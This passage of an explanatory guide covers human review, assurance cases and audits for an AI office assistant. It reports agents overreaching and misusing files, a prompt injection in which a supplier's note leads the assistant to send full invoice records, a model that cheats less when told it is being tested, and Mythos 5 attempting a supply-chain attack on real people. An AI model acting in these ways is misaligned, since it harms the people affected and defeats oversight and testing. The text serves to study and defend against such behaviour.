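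But there is other evidence of fatigue. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them, and the paper describes users who switched it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. People choose which incidents to report, so 80 in 290 is not an estimate for all users. But Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips the prompts. A rejection rate measured on people who answer prompts leaves out those who have turned them off.

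Anthropic used the study to support replacing most of the prompts in its own product with automated review, in which a model checks each action and blocks those it judges too risky. Automated review became the default for new sessions on several plans that month. The model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The comparison is persuasive for clearly dangerous commands, but those are an easy case for a model. In the earlier test of permission checkers in three coding agents, the checkers wrongly approved more than half of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Anthropic also reports *r* without *g*, since it gives no figure for how often either the testers or the automated check refused good requests. The company benefits if users accept fewer interruptions, since it reports that customers get more work done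 that way. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Yan's study of everyday tasks

A study from the same month found much better reviewers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other 7 overreached, such as reading the user's private messages. Yan compared three designs:

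- 34 people approved or rejected every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, so they blocked about 60%. They also let through 94.1% of the required actions.
- 44 people decided only the ten actions that a model had referred to them, which included all seven overreaching ones. They blocked 54%.
- 35 people first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This design blocked only 40%.

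The standing rules were meant to give users firmer control, but people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Yan also found that people felt about equally in control in all three designs, so a survey in which staff say they feel in control of the office assistant would be weak evidence that they are.

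The 60% figure depends on what counts as overreach. Among the people who reviewed every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many users might welcome. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. If we leave out the airport call, these reviewers blocked 68% of the overreaching actions.

### Why the results differ

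Fatigue explains little of the gap between 13.6% and 60%. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, so they should be compared with Anthropic's testers early in a session, who rejected only about 17%.

The frequency of bad actions could explain much more. In Yan's simulated day, 39% of the actions were bad, so people soon learned to expect them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, making targets rare reduced the odds of catching one from about 13 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. The same proportional change in odds would lower the catch rate of Yan's reviewers from 60% to about 21%, close to the result for fresh testers. This estimate is rough because searching an image differs from reading a request and the frequencies don't match exactly.

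The participants also had different tasks. Yan told participants that their task was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". The testers were coding when the prompts interrupted them, in an environment where nothing of theirs was at risk. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and found that how closely people check an agent depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Someone who approves payments from a real bank account may well take more care than the testers did, at least for the first few payments.

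The wording of the prompts may matter too. Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Coding agents usually show the command itself. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine-looking command that runs a script whose contents the user cannot see. But Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, which should have been easier to catch than an unrequested offer of travel insurance.

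Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so they don't show how much each contributed. For the office assistant, the frequency and the reviewer's other work look more like those in Anthropic's study, but the prompts look more like those in Yan's, so the buyer should not use either study's figure.

### Showing what an action would complete

Some bad requests look harmless even to an attentive reviewer. Suppose the head of finance tells the assistant to send the auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note then leads the assistant to copy the full invoice records into a file, and it asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing both the original instruction and where the file's contents came from.

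*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used this example in a November 2026 study of what an approval prompt should show. The study assigned 80 volunteers to four displays, 20 to each. Every volunteer decided on six good and six bad requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests rejected | Good requests approved | Median time |
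|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would complete | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the value of arranging them is less certain. After adjustment, the final display reduced approvals of bad requests by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either display.

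Half of the requests in this study were bad, and Hossain and colleagues call for further studies that vary the frequency. Frequency affects whether a change of display is worthwhile, as well as reviewers' attention. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were bad and the rates in the table stayed the same, moving from the short description to the final display would stop about 3 more bad requests, but it would also reject about 58 more good ones and roughly double the reviewing time. That could be worthwhile for large payments, but probably not for routine ones.

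The display also depends on the program that tracks where each file's contents came from, which recognised 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. When the program misses a violation, the reviewer sees a reassuring summary, which could be worse than no summary. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing people with deliberately wrong summaries, and the office assistant's buyer could include a few among the planted requests.

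### Reviewers behind an automated check

A supplier could run an automated check first and have people review only the requests it passes. The two miss rates can be multiplied if people are as good at catching the bad requests the check missed as they are at catching the rest. On that assumption, if the check misses 11% of bad requests and people miss 86%, about 9.5% get through both.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the testers added little to the automated check. The check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of those, or 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the 937 that the check stopped alone.

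*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found a similar pattern in face recognition. When operators made the software's settings stricter, it produced fewer false matches, but people found the remaining ones harder to catch. An automated check also makes bad requests rarer among those that reviewers see, which should lower the detection rate further. A supplier that adds or improves a check therefore has to retest its reviewers on the kinds of request that get past it.

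### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency known as automation bias
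- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An assistant that only answers questions and pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but the rules are still a useful guide to what a reviewer needs.

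Article 14 sets no detection rate or test. A regulator might reasonably read "effectively" as requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors, but the article does not define the word. A reviewer can also be fully aware of automation bias and still approve a payment without reading it after reviewing dozens of others. Technical standards could supply the missing details, but the European Parliament reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

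Requiring two reviewers helps only if each catches a fair share of errors and they don't make the same mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6% of bad requests would together catch about 25%. The benefit would be smaller if both were looking at two faces that really are alike, or if one assumed that the other had checked.

### A reviewer claim for the office assistant

The supplier or the buyer could add this claim to the one about the payment gate. The thresholds are examples.

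| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version and settings | Release 4.2, with prompts that show the payee, the amount, the invoice and the last payment to the same payee |
| Population of use | Payment requests that the finance department's approvers handle in sessions of at most 40, where about 1 request in 100 is bad |
| Assumed attacker | Someone who can send a false invoice but cannot change the supplier's payment history |
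| Failure event | An approver accepts a bad request, or rejects a good one |
| Measure | Share of bad requests rejected, and share of good requests approved |
| Threshold | At least 80% of bad requests and at least 95% of good ones |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Exclusions | Faults that nobody could find from the prompt and the linked files |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or any change to the prompt, the approvers, the session limit or the automated checks |

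With 100 planted requests, the approvers would meet the threshold for bad requests if they accepted at most 13. A team that truly rejected 90% would pass about 88% of the time. But if 1 in 100 requests is planted, the test needs 10,000 requests in total. An office that makes 412 payments a month would take about two years to handle that many, and the claim would have expired by then.

A smaller test of thirty planted requests, with at most two accepted, would also be enough and would take about seven months, but the same team would pass it only 41% of the time. Planting 1 bad request in 20 would shorten the larger test to about five months. The claim should then state that frequency, because the result would probably be too favourable for an office where bad requests are rarer. The supplier could also pool results from many customers, but the claim would then describe their average approver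 rather than the three people in this office.

The results should also be reported separately for each approver. If three people share the 100 planted requests equally, all 13 permitted mistakes could come from one of them, who would have caught only about 20 of 33. Since the assistant needs just one approval for each payment, a bad request that reached that person would be much more likely to be approved than the average suggests.

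Ordinary code can enforce some of the conditions. The gate can stop showing requests to an approver who has handled forty, and it can leave out any "don't ask again" button. It could also keep the "approve" button inactive for the first ten seconds, which would have prevented anyone from approving forty payments in three minutes. But people can wait ten seconds without reading the request, so the supplier would still have to plant bad requests to find out whether the delay helped.

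## Combining tested claims into an assurance case

Even if the office assistant has passed its tests for leaks, stated confidence, citations and payments, the buyer still has to decide whether staff should use it. No single test result is enough to make that decision, so an assurance case has to show why the results together justify it.

### A small case for the office assistant

The top claim should cover a stated use, because a claim that "the assistant is safe" would need evidence about everything anyone might do with it. The buyer's top claim is that release 4.2 is acceptable for the next twelve months for permanent staff who use it to ask factual questions about the organisation's files, send email and make payments. The claim excludes contractors and the legal department. "Acceptable" means that the assistant meets the thresholds the buyer set before testing.

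One claim from each area supports it. The results are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of attempted tasks that involve writing to somebody leak protected information | 299 tasks based on the staff's logs | No leaks found |
| Answers stated at 90% confidence or more are right at least 85% of the time | 300 such answers, compared with the current files | 270 right |
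| At least 90% of citations support their statements | One random citation from each of 300 answers | 18 did not |
| No payment runs without a valid approval | Inspection of accounts and keys, fault tests, three months of bank records | Every payment matched an approval, and the gate blocked every fault test |

The argument is that the assistant is acceptable if these four claims are true and nothing else about this use could do serious harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call the last condition a side claim, and it also needs evidence. They would allow an unsupported placeholder for it in early drafts of a case, as a reminder that something is missing.

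The side claim is the weak part of this case. The case doesn't cover how long the supplier keeps the files or approvers who accept a false invoice without reading it. The buyer could add claims about both, or narrow the top claim, for example by leaving out payments.

### Joint confidence

Suppose the buyer has studied the evidence and is 95% sure of each claim. That leaves a 5% doubt about each, and the chance that at least one claim is false can be as high as the sum of the doubts:

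P(at least one false) ≤ 4 × 0.05 = 0.20

If the buyer has 95% confidence in each of the four claims, they are guaranteed only 80% confidence that all four are true. That minimum applies when no two claims can be false together. If the claims are independent, joint confidence is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. The side claim could also be false, so if the buyer is only 90% sure of it, the minimum falls to 70%.

To guarantee 95% confidence in the four claims together, the buyer would have to be 98.75% sure of each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this calculation for part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. Each of that part's seven components needed about 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall. They doubt that anyone could be that sure of judgements about future events, and a full case would have many more components.

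These percentages are degrees of belief, whereas the 95% attached to a sampling test is the minimum probability that the test fails an assistant that breaks the claim. An assistant that breaks one sampled claim still has to pass the test for that claim, so it passes the whole set at most 5% of the time, however many other tests are added. The 80% is how sure a reader should be that everything in the case is true.

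Accepting a weaker claim is often the easiest way to gain confidence. The 299 tasks without a leak rule out a leakage rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, and a rate of 2% or more at about 99.8%. A buyer who can tolerate a 2% rate therefore gets the higher confidence without further tests.

### Why good results may not combine

Reynolds argues that two results form a chain only if they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence bridges the difference. In one example, vendors advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

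The tests of the office assistant all used the same release in the same office, but they did not all cover the same answers. The confidence claim is about answers stated at 90% or more, while the citation claim is about all answers. Both claims could hold and a manager could still be wrong to conclude from them that nine in ten confident answers have a good citation. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are confident, each answer has one citation, and 100 citations are bad. If all the bad citations belong to confident answers, 20% of confident answers have a bad citation. The tester can avoid this error by recording confidence and citation support for the same answers.

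A mechanism that supports one claim can undermine another. The payment gate shows the approver a payee and an amount, so if the assistant pays salaries, the gate discloses a colleague's salary to the approver. A leak test that examined only outgoing messages would miss this disclosure.

### Looking for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to defeat a claim. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is inadequate, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An unapproved payment in the bank's records would rebut the payment claim.

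People who build a case tend to overlook its faults. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having another team argue that the top claim is false. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

Suppose outsiders raise three objections to the office assistant's case, all of them undercutting.

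**The test population differs from real use.** Of the 300 confident answers in the test, 240 were about the staff handbook, of which 95% were right, and 60 were about contracts, of which 70% were right. A critic objects that staff may ask about contracts more often than in the test. If a share *s* of confident answers concerns contracts, accuracy is 95% − 25% × *s*, which falls to 85% when *s* reaches 40%. In the logs, the share never exceeded 24% in any month of the past year, so the buyer rejects the defeater. Because the 70% figure is based on only 60 answers, the buyer decides to retest if the share passes 30%. The objection would have succeeded if the top claim had included the legal department, where most questions are about contracts.

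**The grader misses failures.** A model graded the leak test, and a critic doubts that it would notice every leak. The tester gives the grader 100 messages with known leaks, and it catches 80. Its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 72%, in which case 299 tasks without a flagged leak are too few to rule out a leak rate of 1%, and the tester would need 415. The buyer runs another 116 tasks, and the grader flags none. This repairs the case only if the known leaks resemble the ones the assistant would produce. If most of the 20 missed leaks were facts that a recipient could infer, people should read the messages to check for leaks of that kind.

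**The system behaves differently when it suspects a test.** This objection is the hardest to answer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

### How much a recognised test is worth

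A model may suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance and argues that it matters more than awareness. In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

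A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice spent only a couple of days on this, used one environment for the comparison, and calls the result very tentative. But if the office assistant's leaks fell by the same factor during tests, a measured limit of 1% would mean a limit of about 5% in service.

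Bad results do not lose value as evidence in the same way. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. A leak in a test of the office assistant should therefore count in full, although a clean run may deserve less weight.

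The buyer can reduce the doubt by running the leak test with and without a line that announces a test, and by checking messages the assistant has sent in ordinary work. Some doubt remains, because the assistant might treat every task as a possible test. The buyer accepts this remaining doubt and records the decision.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for such records, based on a review of 46 papers. It covers what, when, who, why, where and how. The buyer's card might look like this:

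| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | The assistant may leak less in tests than in service |
| When | Found in March, in release 4.2 |
| Who | An outside tester raised it, and the head of finance accepted the remaining doubt |
| Why | One added line cut another model's cheating from 34% to 7% |
| Where | The claims about leaks, confidence and citations, but not the payment gate |
| How | Check 100 random sent messages a month, and reopen the case after any leak or change of model |

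After three months without a leak, those 300 messages would support the 1% claim without any staged test. However, somebody has to read the staff's email, so the organisation should tell the staff and limit who reads it.

### When a claim lapses

A claim lapses when the system or its use changes enough that the old evidence may no longer apply.

| Change | Leaks | Stated confidence | Citations | Payments |
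|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Retest | Retest | Retest | Still holds |
| New tool | Retest tasks that use it | Retest if it supplies answers | Retest if it supplies sources | Inspect whether it can make payments |
| New standing instructions | Retest | Retest | Retest | Still holds |
| New users | Test their tasks | Test their questions | Test their questions | Review the list of approvers |

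In Moon's study, adding one short sentence to the prompt made a trained model answer most of the questions it had been declining. Standing instructions are easy to overlook because changing them looks like a minor edit.

A retest needs new tasks because the supplier may have tuned the new version to the old ones. The old tasks are still useful for a quick comparison. If the new version leaks on several of them, it may not be worth testing further.

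Retesting the claims about leaks, stated confidence and citations takes about 1,000 graded outputs. This would be expensive if the supplier updated its model every month, so the buyer should ask for notice of changes and for access to the old version while testing the new one. If that is impossible, the buyer can switch off whatever depends on the lapsed claim. For example, the assistant could stop sending email but keep answering staff questions.

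### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no test of behaviour can show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one. A clean result is therefore equally probable whether or not the model has a hidden objective, so the evidence scores zero on the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss.

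The argument is convincing for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. If the concealment is imperfect, the model will sometimes fail a test, so clean results are some evidence against an imperfectly hidden objective, though nobody knows how much. The Mythos 5 incident was discovered during a test, so tests can reveal bad behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu could accept this, because finding an objective is different from showing that there is none. They say they would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

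They also concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims with moderate consequences, such as limits on bias or robustness to specified changes. For hidden objectives, they propose adding three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.
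- Activation patching changes part of that activity to see whether the behaviour changes too. This tests whether the part causes the behaviour or merely accompanies it.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the training produced the mechanism that the developer credits.

Each method can mislead. A probe may detect something that only accompanies deception in the test examples, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want all three methods to agree, and they accept that the methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question. They think outside verifiers could already run probes and some patching on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the model's contents sealed. Full patching on models above 405 billion parameters is still an aspiration.

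The claims in the office assistant's case mostly avoid the problem. Those about leaks, stated confidence and citations concern how often something happens in ordinary work, so sampling suits them, apart from the doubt that arises if the model recognises a test. The payment claim does not depend on the model's objectives, because the gate would stop any unapproved payment. But the leak result would not support a claim that the assistant "would never try to pass secrets to a competitor". An assistant with that objective could wait for one valuable file and stay far below a 1% leakage rate.

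### What outside assessors need to see

A buyer may want someone independent to check the supplier's evidence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that an assessor should examine how an organisation built and manages a system as well as what the system produces. Their method begins with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage. The assessor then interviews those people, studies the data and test results, rates the system against a list of good practices and writes a report with recommendations. They tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. The results were encouraging but preliminary, since there were only two pilots and the method's designers ran both.

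The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists the information that assessors may need:

- the requirements that set the limits of the system's use
- its inputs, including training data, and its outputs
- the algorithm and its parameters
- how the organisation monitors and changes the system
- documents about its management

Some assessments need only part of this. An assessor could check the office assistant's four claims using the test plan, the individual results, the graders' labels, the permissions, the gate's code and the bank records. None of these claims requires access to the model's parameters, though a claim about hidden objectives would.

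The roadmap reports that companies often withhold information because they fear exposing commercial secrets, or because nobody has told them what an assessor needs. It suggests secure enclaves and shared guidelines as remedies. It also favours developing professional certification or registration for individual assessors before accrediting firms, because the technical standards accreditation would rely on are still few and narrow.

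An outside assessment can be useful even when it is far from fully independent. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before its release. It relied on access through a programming interface, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR published these terms with its conclusions, so readers can judge how much weight the conclusions deserve. Time also limits outside assessments. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get far less time before a release.

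### Outside audits in the United States

The most immediate US commitments are voluntary, made under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

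Legislators have proposed firmer rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a federal draft from June that would have the director of CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, license and oversee "independent verification organizations". IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* adds that large developers would face an audit twice a year, and that the Illinois legislature had just passed its own bill requiring independent audits. A New York State bill would have regulators specify how much access developers must give accredited verifiers, which addresses the problem the UK roadmap identifies.

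The proposals also differ on what should happen after a bad assessment. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, written by an advocate of such bodies, compares three of them as they stood in June. The federal draft would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene, Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter a release, and OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role.

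These measures are aimed mainly at the developers of the most powerful models and at catastrophic risks. An audit of the company that makes the office assistant's model would not establish whether the assistant leaks salaries in this office. The buyer's best chance of getting the test records, the gate's code and notice of changes is to write them into the contract before signing.
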